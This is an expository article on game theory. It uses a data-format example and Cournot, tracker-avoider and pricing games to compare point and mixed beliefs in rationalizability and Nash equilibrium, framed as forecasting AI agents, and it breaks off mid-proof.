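# Predicting how AI agents play against mixed populations: rationalizability, equilibrium and the form of beliefs

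## What does a player believe about the others, and why does the form of the belief matter?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. It began with chess and gambling, and economists, biologists and computer scientists now use it too (Nachbar 2023, *Game Theory Basics I*). It also applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps and deal with people and other programs along the way. These agents are now usually built on a language model.

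Forecasting how an AI agent will treat a counterpart requires some account of what the agent expects the counterpart to do. The agent may expect a single choice, X, or it may assign probabilities to several, such as 60% to X and 40% to Y. The difference often matters little, but in some games a strategy that is never best if the agent expects a single choice is best if it considers several possible. A forecaster who wrongly assumes that the agent expects a single choice can then rule out the strategy the agent goes on to play.

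### A game with a safe option

A game has a set of players, a set of strategies each player can choose from (the player's strategy set), and a payoff for each player at every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome, and it can reflect money, completed tasks or anything else the player cares about. Each player chooses without seeing what the others have chosen.

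In the game below, the row player chooses A, B or H and the column player chooses X or Y. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff, and the second is the column player's.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **H** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

A program might send data to a partner whose software reads one of two formats. It can send version A, which suits the first format and fails with the second, version B, which does the reverse, or version H, a plain version that works tolerably with both. The partner gains only from whichever of A or B suits its format.

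A player's belief assigns probabilities to what the other players will do. A point belief assigns probability 1 to a single choice by each of them, while a mixed belief spreads probability over several choices. A strategy's expected payoff under a belief is the average of its payoffs, weighted by these probabilities. A best reply to the belief is an available strategy with the highest expected payoff.

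The row player can hold only two point beliefs in this game. If it is certain of X, it expects 3 from A, 2 from H and 0 from B, so A is the best reply. If it is certain of Y, B is the best reply. H is second best in both cases, so it is never a best reply to a point belief.

Now suppose the row player thinks X has probability $p$. Its expected payoffs are $3p$ from A, $3(1-p)$ from B and 2 from H. H does at least as well as A when $p \le 2/3$, and at least as well as B when $p \ge 1/3$. So H is a best reply when $1/3 \le p \le 2/3$, and the only best reply when $p$ is strictly inside that range.

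| Probability of X | A earns | B earns | H earns | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0 | 2 | A |
| 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 | A |
| 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2 | H |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | H |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2 | H |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | B |
| 0% | 0 | 3 | 2 | B |

So the two kinds of belief give different results even in a finite game with two players and five strategies in total. The difference doesn't depend on infinite strategy sets, though they can widen it.

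In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) argues that a player who must choose without knowing the others' choices is rational if an internally consistent set of beliefs justifies the choice, whether or not it proves optimal afterwards. H meets this standard because it is the best choice for a row player who is unsure enough about what the column player will do, even though another choice would always have paid 3 in hindsight.

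(A caution about words. Throughout, "strategy" without an adjective means a definite choice such as X. If one counted "toss a coin between X and Y" as a strategy in its own right, then certainty that the column player tosses the coin would be a kind of point belief, and H would be the best reply to it. Bernheim's definitions allow either reading. The gap described here is the one that appears when the things believed in are definite choices.)

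### Is H just a bad strategy?

Game theorists' standard test for whether a strategy such as H is a poor choice is strict dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it yields a higher expected payoff whatever the other players do. Neither A nor B dominates H, since each earns nothing in one of the columns. But this doesn't rule out dominance by a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's own strategies. A mixed strategy can dominate a strategy that no single alternative dominates.

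Suppose the row player plays A with probability $q$ and B otherwise. This earns $3q$ against X and $3(1-q)$ against Y. To dominate H, both payoffs would have to exceed 2, so their sum would have to exceed 4. The sum is always 3, so no mixture of A and B dominates H.

Whether the form of the belief matters for H depends on H's payoff, $h$, with the row player's other payoffs held fixed. If $h$ is below 1.5, an even mixture of A and B earns 1.5 in either column and dominates H, so H is not a best reply to any belief. If $h$ is at least 1.5 but below 3, H is a best reply when the probability of X lies between $1-h/3$ and $h/3$, but never to a point belief. If $h$ is at least 3, H is a best reply under both kinds of belief. The form of the belief therefore matters over half of the range between A's worst and best payoffs, so the difference does not require a precise value of $h$.

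Nachbar analyzes a similar game in which the risky strategies have payoffs of 10 or 0. The even mixture of them dominates the safe strategy if the safe payoff is 4. If the safe payoff is 6, nothing dominates the safe strategy, and it is a best reply whenever the opponent's first choice has probability between 2/5 and 3/5. He also proves that in any finite two-player game, a strategy is strictly dominated if and only if it is never a best reply to a mixed belief. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, explains the easy direction, that a dominated strategy is never a best reply. The dominating mixture does better against each definite choice by the opponents, so it also does better on any weighted average of those choices. The converse is harder to prove, and with three or more players it holds only if beliefs may treat the opponents' choices as correlated.

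Point beliefs have no such match with dominance. A player who considers only point beliefs throws out H although nothing dominates it. (Rationalizability, the concept in Bernheim's title, comes from applying the best-reply test over and over to whatever strategies are left.)

A forecaster needs to know more about a player's preferences when the player's belief is mixed. To find the best reply to a point belief, it is enough to know that the player ranks 3 above 2 and 2 above 0. Changing the 2 to 0.1 or 2.9 would not change the answer. With a mixed belief, the sizes of the payoffs also matter, because the player is comparing a sure payoff with a gamble. Suppose the row player's payoffs in the table were sums of money, and the row player valued money by its square root, a simple way to model dislike of risk. H would then be a best reply for any probability of X between about 18% and 82%, compared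 with 33% to 67% before. Nachbar shows that the same transformation can even make a dominated strategy a best reply. In the version of his game where the safe option pays 4, taking square roots makes it the unique best reply to an even split. He also points out that an experimenter controls the prizes in a game but cannot directly observe how the subjects value them. An agent that chooses H may therefore be uncertain about the other player, cautious about risk, or both.

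### The equilibria of the game

Unlike the concepts so far, Nash equilibrium also requires, in effect, that beliefs be correct. It is a profile, meaning one strategy for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to what the others actually play. The equilibrium is pure if nobody randomizes and mixed otherwise. Some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium, but every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize. Nachbar traces this result to Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*.

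Osborne gives a convenient check. In an equilibrium, every strategy that a player uses with positive probability must earn that player the same expected payoff, and every strategy left unused must earn no more than that. In the A/B/H game, exactly these profiles pass:

- the row player chooses A and the column player chooses X;
- the row player chooses B and the column player chooses Y;
- the row player chooses H and the column player chooses X with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3, ends included.

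There are no other equilibria. The column player's expected payoff is the probability of A if it plays X and the probability of B if it plays Y, so it prefers X when A is more likely than B, and Y when B is more likely. If X has probability above 2/3, the row player's only best reply is A, which makes the column player strictly prefer X, so the only equilibrium is (A, X). Below 1/3, the same reasoning leads to (B, Y). Strictly between 1/3 and 2/3, the row player chooses H, and the column player gets nothing from either action, so it has no reason to change. At exactly 2/3, A and H tie, but the row player can't mix them in equilibrium, because any chance of A would make the column player strictly prefer X and raise the probability of X to 1. The row player must therefore choose H for certain at 2/3, and likewise at 1/3.

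H and a definite X are not a pure equilibrium, because the row player would gain 1 by switching to A. An analyst who looked only for pure equilibria would conclude that nobody plays H, and would miss a continuum of equilibria in which the row player always plays H.

These mixed equilibria have a weakness that Osborne describes for mixed equilibria in general. A player who randomizes in equilibrium is indifferent between the strategies it mixes, so it has no positive reason to mix them in the right proportions. The column player here is an extreme case, because against H it earns zero from X, from Y and from every mixture of the two. Its payoffs give it no reason to randomize at all, let alone with suitable odds.

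### Where mixed beliefs come from

A player in a mixed equilibrium need not randomize. Osborne models each role in the game as a large pool of individuals, with each play pairing one individual drawn at random from each pool. If a fraction $p$ of the column pool always chooses X and the rest always choose Y, the row player faces X with probability $p$, just as if every member of the column pool chose X with probability $p$. His example is Matching Pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. In its only equilibrium, both players randomize evenly. That equilibrium equally well describes populations in which half of each pool always shows heads, the other half always shows tails, and no one randomizes. Bernheim makes the same point in passing, that one can find mixed equilibria plausible without believing that anybody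 plays a mixed strategy.

This is why a player whose opponents come from a mixed population, a pool of agents that play differently, needs a mixed belief. Against a column pool split evenly between X and Y, H earns 2 in every encounter, while A and B each earn 1.5 on average. The row player may know that each opponent always plays the same action. But as Nachbar notes, if matching is random and anonymous, the opponent's play is still effectively random to the player. The player doesn't know which opponent it has met. If it could find out before choosing, it would earn 3 every time, and a point belief would be appropriate.

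Variety can come from differences in payoffs as well as in habits. Nachbar describes an idea of John Harsanyi's, in which a player is unsure of its opponent's payoffs. The player forecasts one definite choice for each set of payoffs the opponent might have, so its uncertainty about the payoffs gives it a probability distribution over the opponent's choices. A pool of agents with different goals would produce mixed beliefs in this way even if anyone who knew an agent's goals could predict its choices perfectly.

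To illustrate rationalizability, Bernheim built a game with four strategies for each player and justified several of them by a chain of certainties: one player is sure of the other's choice, sure of what the other is sure of, and so on round a cycle. He then added, "Such point forecasts are unrealistic, and are employed here for expositional purposes only". In general, he continued, strategies are justified by beliefs that spread probability over several possibilities. His remark about the example is a judgement about plausibility, which he does not prove. He later treats point beliefs formally in the same paper.

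Point beliefs are sometimes sensible. Bernheim borrows a case from Thomas Schelling in which two people must meet in New York City without having arranged a place. Two natives tend to succeed by going to Grand Central Station, and two tourists by going to the Empire State Building, so people in either group can reasonably be nearly certain where the other person will go. But if a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's leaning, no single place stands out. A point belief suits a population that shares one convention until enough players with a different convention join.

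The payoffs determine how much of the column pool must make the same choice before the row player can safely treat that choice as certain. Suppose the row player treats the most common choice as certain. If 80% of the pool plays X, this does no harm, since A is the best reply anyway. At 60%, the row player still chooses A, which earns 1.8 when H would have earned 2. At an even split, choosing A earns half a point, or 25%, less per encounter than choosing H.

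Experience doesn't fix the problem if the player forms the wrong kind of belief from it. Osborne compares two simple learning rules for players who meet repeatedly. Under best response dynamics, each player expects the others to do whatever they did last time, which is a point belief. Under fictitious play, the player counts how often each action has occurred and takes those frequencies as its belief. Suppose the row player meets a long series of random opponents from the evenly split pool. Under the first rule, it plays A after meeting an X and B after meeting a Y. This matches the next opponent half the time, so the player averages 1.5, and it never plays H however long the series runs. Under the second rule, it may start with A or B, but once it has met one X and one Y, its belief is even and H is the best reply. Early on, a run of similar opponents can still make it switch from H. As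 the count grows, the observed share of X settles near one half, well inside the range from 1/3 to 2/3 where H is best, and the player stays with H.

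## How does each concept decide which strategies are reasonable?

A row player that learns only from experience, as in those last examples, doesn't consider why anyone in the column pool chooses X or Y. Rationalizability takes those reasons into account. If the row player knows that the column player also chooses sensibly, it shouldn't expect a choice that no sensible column player would make, and it should assume that the column player reasons the same way about the row player.

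Bernheim bases rationalizability on two premises. Players treat each other's choices as uncertain events, and it is common knowledge that every player maximizes its expected payoff under some probability assessment that fits what it knows. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. He also assumes that the payoffs are common knowledge, though he considers this restriction inessential. The premises don't require beliefs to be correct, or two players to agree about a third.

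Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently reached the same concept by asking what one can infer about a game's outcome from the players' rationality and information alone.

### Chains of beliefs

To justify a choice, the row player needs a belief that makes it a best reply. Each column choice that this belief gives positive probability must also be a best reply to some belief the row player can attribute to the column player. That belief must pass the same test, and so on without end. Bernheim calls a strategy rationalizable if some such chain of beliefs supports it, and point-rationalizable if a chain of only point beliefs does.

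A strategy can be a best reply to some belief and still not be rationalizable. In Bernheim's four-by-four game from earlier, the row player's fourth strategy is a best reply only to beliefs that give some probability to the column player's fourth, which is never a best reply. So neither player's fourth strategy is rationalizable. Each player's first and third strategies are rationalizable because they form a cycle, in which each is a best reply to certainty that the opponent will play the next. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose their second strategies and get 3 each. Bernheim points out that if both play only their first and third strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5.

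*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) restates Pearce's definition in terms of sets, which avoids having to check infinitely many beliefs one at a time. If each player has a set of strategies, and every strategy in it is a best reply to some belief that gives probability only to strategies in the other players' sets, then all the strategies in these sets are rationalizable. This is because every strategy that a belief relies on can itself be justified by a belief about strategies in the same sets. The paper credits Tan and Werlang, and Brandenburger and Dekel, with the theorem that a game's rationalizable profiles are exactly those that players can choose while it is common belief among them that everyone is rational.

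### Removing strategies round by round

An elimination procedure finds the same strategies. Write $S_i$ for player $i$'s strategy set, $u_i$ for its payoff, and the subscript $-i$ for everyone except $i$. Let $B$ be a collection that contains some strategies for each player. If the others will choose from $B$, the strategies that a point belief can justify for player $i$ are

$$\lambda_i(B)=\{s_i\in S_i:\ \text{for some } s_{-i}\in B_{-i},\ \ u_i(s_i,s_{-i})\ge u_i(t_i,s_{-i})\ \text{for all } t_i\in S_i\}.$$

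For mixed beliefs, a probability distribution $\mu$ over $B_{-i}$ takes the place of the definite combination $s_{-i}$, and expected payoffs take the place of payoffs:

$$\Lambda_i(B)=\{s_i\in S_i:\ \text{for some } \mu \text{ on } B_{-i},\ \ E_\mu[u_i(s_i,\cdot)]\ge E_\mu[u_i(t_i,\cdot)]\ \text{for all } t_i\in S_i\}.$$

Bernheim requires $\mu$ to treat different opponents' choices as independent. Start with the full strategy sets $S$, apply one of the rules to all players at once, apply it again to whatever is left, and keep going. The strategies that survive every round are

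$$P=\bigcap_{k\ge 1}\lambda^k(S)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R=\bigcap_{k\ge 1}\Lambda^k(S).$$

Under conditions given below, $P$ contains exactly the point-rationalizable strategies and $R$ exactly the rationalizable ones. With two players, the procedure for $R$ is equivalent to repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies.

To see the two procedures come apart over several rounds, give the partner in the data-format example a third option, Z, a converter that reads every version at some cost to the partner. The partner's other payoffs also change a little:

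| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **H** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

With point beliefs, the first round eliminates H, because A or B does better against each definite choice by the column player. Z survives that round because it is the best reply to H. Once H is eliminated, Z is not a best reply to any remaining strategy, so the second round eliminates it. The procedure then stops, leaving A and B for the row player and X and Y for the column player.

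With mixed beliefs, no strategy is eliminated. H is still the best reply to an even split between X and Y, and Z earns 2 against an even split between A and B, where X and Y earn 1.5. A forecaster who wrongly assumed point beliefs would therefore misjudge the row player and, as a result, the column player too.

Apt points out in *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* that Bernheim and Pearce eliminate strategies differently. Bernheim compares each strategy with every strategy in the original game, including those already removed, while Pearce compares it only with those that remain. The two procedures give the same result if every belief has a best reply in the original game, because a best reply to a belief about surviving strategies also survives and so remains available for comparison with worse replies.

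### What survives, and how it relates to equilibrium

Bernheim proves that if strategy sets are compact and payoffs are continuous, both procedures find the right sets and leave every player at least one strategy. For a set of numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the interval from 0 to 1 with its endpoints. Payoffs are continuous if a small change in anyone's choice changes them only slightly. Finite games always meet both conditions. At least one strategy survives because each round leaves a nonempty compact set inside the previous one, and a shrinking sequence of such sets always has at least one point in common.

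Strategies can be point-rationalizable even in a game with no pure equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the player who wants a match shows heads if it is certain the other will show heads, and the other player shows heads if it is certain the first will show tails. The best replies form a cycle through all four strategies, so all four are point-rationalizable.

Two inclusions follow quickly from the definitions:

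$$\text{strategies in pure Nash equilibria}\ \subseteq\ P\ \subseteq\ R.$$

A strategy in a pure equilibrium is a best reply to certainty about the others' equilibrium strategies. Those strategies are also best replies, so no round of elimination removes any of them. A point belief is a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one possibility, so any strategy that survives with point beliefs also survives with mixed ones.

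The inclusions apply to each player's strategies separately, not to whole profiles. In the converter game, A and Y each belong to a pure equilibrium, but a row player certain of X and a column player certain of B will choose A and Y and get nothing, even though both reasoned correctly from their mistaken beliefs.

### Certainty about a randomized strategy

H is also the best reply if the row player is certain that the column player tosses a coin to choose between X and Y. Bernheim shows in a footnote that this certainty and a mixed belief over X and Y can still differ at the next step in the chain.

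If the row player is certain that the column player tosses a coin to choose between X and Y, it must think that the column player is willing to do so, which requires a single belief that makes both X and Y best replies. If the row player is instead unsure whether the column player will choose X or Y, it can attribute one belief to a column player that chooses X and a different belief to one that chooses Y.

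No belief makes both X and Y best replies in the converter game. X earns three times the probability of A, and Y earns three times the probability of B. If these are equal, each is at most 1.5, which is less than the 2 that Z earns. A rational column player might therefore randomize between X and Z or between Y and Z, but not between X and Y. A earns the row player 3 in the first case, and B earns 3 in the second. H earns only 2, so it is never a best reply to any randomized strategy that a rational column player would use.

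H is still rationalizable, because the row player may be unsure whether the column player expects A and will choose X, or expects B and will choose Y.

| What the players may believe | Row player's surviving choices | Column player's surviving choices |
|---|---|---|
| A definite choice is certain | A, B | X, Y |
| One particular randomized strategy is certain | A, B | X, Y, Z |
| Any mixed belief over definite choices | A, B, H | X, Y, Z |

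(The middle row lists only the definite choices. Some randomized strategies also survive there.)

H is therefore not part of any equilibrium of this game, even a mixed one, because every mixed equilibrium strategy passes the test in the middle row. Yet H is the best choice against a pool in which half the column players expect A and half expect B. No equilibrium includes this situation because, if the whole row pool chose H, all those column players would be wrong about it. But they could easily be wrong if they had never met the row pool before.

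Letting players randomize makes no comparable difference when they hold mixed beliefs. Bernheim proves that in a finite game, every definite choice that appears in a rationalizable mixed strategy is also rationalizable when players can't randomize.

### Reasons for assuming point beliefs

Common knowledge of rationality leads to $R$. Getting $P$ also requires common knowledge that every player is certain of a specific choice by every other player, which is a strong assumption when players can't see what the others are doing. In the lecture slides *Nice Games*, Battigalli (2026) calls point rationalizability "just an auxiliary analytical tool with no conceptual justification".

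That verdict seems a bit too harsh, because Bernheim argues that players can reach $P$ without deep reasoning. Suppose they follow best response dynamics, the learning rule from earlier in which each player plays a best reply to what the others did last time. After one round, everyone's choice is a best reply to some definite choice. After two rounds, it is a best reply to a best reply, and after $k$ rounds, play lies in $\lambda^k(S)$. Bernheim concludes that play gets arbitrarily close to the point-rationalizable strategies from any starting point, and in finite games it eventually stays among them. In the converter game, such players would drop H after one round and Z after two. The same argument works for a pool with random matching, provided that everyone replies to something that someone did in the previous round.

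Other theorists have derived point rationalizability from axioms in which a belief is a set of possibilities without probabilities. Some use it for convenience. Van Sloun (2025), in *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, uses point beliefs about choices because they simplify the analysis and make the results easier to compare with pure equilibria.

### When the two sets coincide

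In a class called "nice" games, the form of the belief doesn't affect which strategies survive. Zimper, in *A note on the equivalence of rationalizability concepts in generalized nice games*, traces this result to Moulin's *Dominance solvability and cournot stability* (1984). A game is nice if each player chooses a number from a closed interval, payoffs are continuous, and, whatever the others do, each player's payoff rises to a single peak and then falls as their own number increases (the peak may be at an end of the interval). Battigalli's examples include oligopoly models, beauty contests and network games.

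To prove this, let $r(y)$ be a player's best reply when it is certain that the others will choose $y$. The single peak makes this reply unique, and continuity ensures that it changes without jumps as $y$ changes. So as $y$ ranges over everything the others might do, $r(y)$ covers the whole interval from the lowest reply $a$ to the highest reply $b$.

If a choice $x$ is below $a$, the player's payoff rises from $x$ to $a$ whatever the others do, because the payoff peaks at $a$ or above. So $a$ strictly dominates $x$, and $x$ isn't a best reply to any mixed belief. By the same argument, $b$ strictly dominates every choice above it. Every best reply to a mixed belief therefore lies between $a$ and $b$, and every number in that range is the best reply to some point belief. The two tests remove the same strategies in the first round. They leave an interval for each player, so the game is still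 nice and the argument applies again in the next round.

Battigalli concludes that the set of rationalizable strategies in a nice game doesn't depend on how cautious the players are, as long as chance plays no part in the outcome. This is because an increasing transformation of the payoffs, such as the square root used earlier, doesn't move a peak or create a second one. Caution can still affect which rationalizable strategy a player with a given mixed belief chooses.

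The A/B/H game shows why the intervals matter. With the row player's options ordered A, H, B, its payoff has a single peak against each of X and Y. But its best reply jumps from A to B, skipping H, because there is no option between X and Y that it could be certain of facing.

The result also depends on each strategy being a single number. Suppose the first player picks $y$ between 0 and 1, and the second player picks two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, from the same range. The first player tries to match $x_1$, and the second player's payoff is $-(x_1-y)^2-(x_2-y^2)^2$. If the second player is certain of $y$, its best reply is $(y, y^2)$. If it is uncertain, its best reply is the expected value of $y$ paired with the expected value of $y^2$. Believing that 0 and 1 are equally likely therefore leads it to play $(1/2, 1/2)$. No point belief can justify that choice, because picking $x_1 = 1/2$ would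 require certainty that $y = 1/2$, and the best reply would then be $(1/2, 1/4)$. Zimper finds that the equivalence still holds if players have several best replies to the same belief, but can fail if strategies have more than one dimension.

### Cournot competition with two firms and with three

Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price, is the standard example of a nice game. Let each firm produce between 0 and 1 at no cost, and let the price be 1 minus total output, even when that is negative and firms must pay to get rid of their output. (If the price stopped at zero, a firm would earn nothing at any quantity once the others produced 1 or more in total, so its payoff would have no single peak.) If the other firms produce $Q$ in total, a firm that produces $q$ earns $q(1-q-Q)$. Its best reply is $(1-Q)/2$, or zero if $Q$ exceeds 1.

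With two firms, neither should produce more than 1/2, the monopoly output, because that is the best reply even if the other firm produces nothing. If the other firm won't produce more than 1/2, the best reply is at least 1/4. If the other firm won't produce less than 1/4, the best reply is at most 3/8.

| Rounds of elimination | Lowest output left | Highest output left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
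| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/8 |
| 5 | 5/16 | 11/32 |

The range halves each round and converges to 1/3, which is the Nash equilibrium output because it is the only output that is a best reply to itself. After ten rounds the range is narrower than 0.001. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore enough to predict equilibrium play in this game. Bernheim proves more generally that, in games with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, players who check their beliefs for enough levels end up close to a rationalizable strategy. He doubts that real players check that many levels.

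With a third firm, the first round again removes every output above 1/2. But the other two firms can still produce any total from 0 to 1, so a firm's best reply can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The second round therefore removes nothing, and the procedure stops. The equilibrium output is 1/4, but every output from 0 to 1/2 is both rationalizable and point-rationalizable. Bernheim and Battigalli both find that the same happens with any larger number of firms.

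It's easy to write down the beliefs behind any of these outputs. A firm that produces 0.4 may be certain that each of its two rivals will produce 0.1, since $(1-0.2)/2=0.4$. It may also think that each rival is certain that its own two rivals will each produce 0.4, since $(1-0.8)/2=0.1$. In general, $q$ is the best response to two rivals who each produce $1/2-q$, and vice versa. Bernheim concedes that extreme outputs require extreme and perhaps improbable conjectures, but these conjectures don't contradict anything the firms know.

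If all three firms produce 0.4, the price is −0.2 and each loses 0.08. If all three produce 0.1, the price is 0.7 and each earns 0.07, slightly more than the equilibrium profit of 0.0625. A forecaster who relies on rationalizability alone can predict only that the price will lie between −0.5 and 1.

Three firms without costs are a borderline case, though. Suppose that producing $q$ costs $cq^2/2$, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. The best reply becomes $(1-Q)/(2+c)$, and with $n$ firms each round multiplies the width of the range by at most $(n-1)/(2+c)$. If this factor is below 1, which means $c>n-3$, the range shrinks to the equilibrium. Otherwise, every output from 0 to $1/(2+c)$ remains. With three firms, any positive $c$ is enough, though the range may shrink slowly. If $c$ is 0.5, the range around the equilibrium output of 2/9 is still about 0.05 wide after ten rounds.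 With ten firms, $c$ would have to exceed 7.

Adding firms hurts the prediction because each firm then responds to more rivals, but it may not if the market grows too. In *On the dominance solvability of large cournot games*, Börgers and Janssen (1995) study markets with many firms and large demand. They find that elimination leads to the equilibrium if and only if the competitive market that these markets approximate meets a further condition.

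### How often elimination leaves a continuum

Bernheim shows that the three-firm result extends beyond Cournot competition. He considers games with compact, convex strategy sets in which best replies are unique and change smoothly with the others' choices. In such a game, a continuum of strategies is point-rationalizable if there is more than one equilibrium, if players who keep replying to each other's last choices don't reach equilibrium from every starting point, or if small departures from an equilibrium grow. He calls the requirements for avoiding all three conditions "extremely demanding".

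Bernheim proves that two equilibria produce a continuum of other rationalizable strategies by drawing a line between them, replacing each point on it with the best reply to that point, and repeating the step. The two ends stay fixed because each equilibrium is a best reply to itself. Since best replies change continuously, an unbroken curve still connects the ends after every step, so infinitely many points remain between them.

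For instance, let two players each choose a number from 0 to 1, and let each player's best reply to $y$ be $3y^2-2y^3$. In the three pure equilibria, both players choose 0, both choose 1/2, or both choose 1. But every number from 0 to 1 is a best reply to some number in that range, so elimination never removes anything. A forecaster who assumes only rationality therefore can't rule out any choice, while expecting one of these equilibria leaves only three possible numbers for each player.

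Bernheim shows that some games have a continuum of point-rationalizable strategies, and still have one after any sufficiently small change in the players' best replies. In other games, the equilibrium is the only point-rationalizable outcome, and this is also true of all sufficiently similar games. Games have this property if best replies react weakly enough to changes in the others' choices, and the reaction must be weaker the more players there are. Bernheim nonetheless calls multiplicity a "severe problem" for predictive theory, and looks to further psychological assumptions to narrow the set of strategies.

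Assuming equilibrium play may not help the forecaster either. In *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2010) study what an analyst can predict about a player's equilibrium behavior when the analyst knows the player's beliefs, its beliefs about others' beliefs and so on, but only up to some level. They find that in a Cournot game with many firms, the analyst can never robustly rule out any output below the monopoly output.

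The surviving set can be narrow enough to be useful even when it contains a continuum of strategies. In one of van Sloun's examples, two firms set prices for similar products, and neither knows the other's cost per unit, which lies between 0 and $\phi$. Each firm forecasts a single price for each cost the rival might have, and is free to think high or low costs more likely. Elimination then narrows the price of a firm with a given cost to a range of width $\phi/4$. If costs can range from 0 to 8, for example, a forecaster who knows a firm's cost can predict its price to within a range of width 2. Learning more about the firms' moderate beliefs wouldn't narrow this range, because only the most optimistic and most pessimistic beliefs about the rival's cost determine its endpoints.

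## What changes when there are infinitely many strategies?

Point beliefs and mixed beliefs can leave the same strategies even in an infinite game. They do so in a nice game, where each player has a continuum of choices, although they differ on whether H survives in the finite A/B/H game. When they do differ in an infinite game, the difference can cover a whole interval of strategies rather than just one. Infinite games can also have beliefs to which no strategy is a best reply, which is impossible in a finite game. Which strategies survive can then depend on details of the elimination procedure that make no difference in finite games.

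### A tracker and an avoider

Suppose a tracker picks a number $x$ from 0 to 1 and an avoider picks a number $y$ from the same range. The tracker's payoff is $-(x-y)^2$ and the avoider's is $(x-y)^2$, so the tracker wants the numbers to be close and the avoider wants them far apart. The strategy sets are compact and the payoffs are continuous, so Bernheim's guarantees apply. The game isn't nice, however, because only the tracker's payoff has a single peak, at $x=y$. The avoider's payoff is lowest there and highest at one end of the range.

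With point beliefs, the first round removes none of the tracker's choices, because each number is the tracker's best reply if it is certain the avoider will pick that number. If the avoider is certain the tracker will pick $x$, its best reply is the end farther from $x$, or either end if $x=1/2$, so the avoider keeps only 0 and 1. In the second round, the tracker can be certain only of 0 or of 1, so it also keeps only those two numbers, and the procedure stops.

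With mixed beliefs, the avoider still keeps only 0 and 1. Its expected payoff is the variance of $x$ plus the squared distance between $y$ and the mean of $x$, which is again highest at an end. But a tracker that thinks the avoider will pick 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise expects to lose

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2,$$

which is smallest at $x=p$. Every number from 0 to 1 is therefore the best reply to some belief about the two surviving choices, and the tracker keeps its whole strategy set.

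The only equilibrium has the tracker at 1/2 and the avoider choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. The tracker's unique best reply to any mixed strategy of the avoider is the mean of $y$, so the tracker doesn't randomize. If it chose a number below 1/2, the avoider would always pick 1, and the tracker would want to move to 1. A number above 1/2 fails for the same reason. When the tracker chooses 1/2, the avoider's best replies are 0 and 1, and it must choose them equally often for the mean to be 1/2. A forecaster who allowed only point beliefs would rule out the tracker's equilibrium choice.

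The tracker's problem is like that of a weather forecaster who states a probability of rain and whose loss is the squared error. If the forecaster could hold only point beliefs, they would always say 0% or 100%.

Treating the most common choice as certain also leads to larger losses than in the A/B/H game. There, a row player that did so lost nothing when 80% of the column pool made the same choice. Here, if 80% of the avoiders pick 1 and the rest pick 0, a tracker at 1 loses 0.2 on average, while a tracker at 0.8 loses 0.16. The mistake increases the tracker's loss whenever the avoiders don't all make the same choice, because the tracker can adjust its own choice to any change in the proportions.

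If both players instead choose from $n+1$ evenly spaced values, $0, 1/n, 2/n, \dots, 1$, with $n$ at least 2, the same reasoning shows that point beliefs leave the tracker with 2 values. Mixed beliefs leave it with all $n+1$, because $k/n$ is its best reply when it believes the avoider picks 1 with probability $k/n$ and 0 otherwise.

| Values on the grid | Tracker keeps with point beliefs | Tracker keeps with mixed beliefs |
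|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 101 | 2 | 101 |
| Continuum | 2 | All |

With three values, the middle one has the same role as H. A finer grid adds more strategies like it, so the gap grows steadily and the continuum game behaves as one would expect from the finite games, which isn't always the case.

### A price game in which some beliefs have no best reply

Apt compares Bernheim's and Pearce's procedures in a game between two firms. Each firm chooses a price above 0 and at most 100, and neither has any costs. The firm with the lower price $p$ sells $100-p$ units and earns $\pi(p)=p(100-p)$, while the other earns nothing. If the prices are equal, the firms split this profit. The profit rises with the price up to 50, where it is 2,500, and then falls.

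A firm that is certain its rival will charge more than 50 should charge 50. But if it is certain that the rival will charge some price $r$ of 50 or less, it has no best reply. Matching $r$ earns half of $\pi(r)$. Any price below $r$ wins the whole market, but a price slightly closer to $r$ always earns more. The first round therefore leaves each firm with only one price, 50.

In the second round, each firm has to be certain that its rival will charge 50. Bernheim's procedure compares 50 with every price in the original game. Against a rival charging 50, a price of 49 earns 2,499 and a price of 50 earns only 1,250, so the procedure removes 50 and leaves no prices. Pearce's procedure compares 50 only with the prices that remain, and 50 survives because there are no others.

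Pearce's result is a poor prediction, since either firm could almost double its profit by cutting its price by 1. Apt accepts Bernheim's empty result, which he takes to mean only that the players have no rational strategy to choose. But real firms still have to charge something, and the empty result depends on each firm insisting on exactly the maximum profit. Suppose instead that a firm is satisfied with any price that earns within some small amount of that maximum. Then any price below 50 is good enough for a firm that is certain its rival will charge very slightly more. The same reasoning justifies the rival's price, so every price below 50 survives with point beliefs.

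### Why mixed beliefs keep every price below 50

With mixed beliefs, every price below 50 survives even if firms insist on the exact maximum. To show this, take any price $a$ below 50 and any price $b$ between $a$ and 50. Suppose a firm believes that its rival never charges more than $b$, and that

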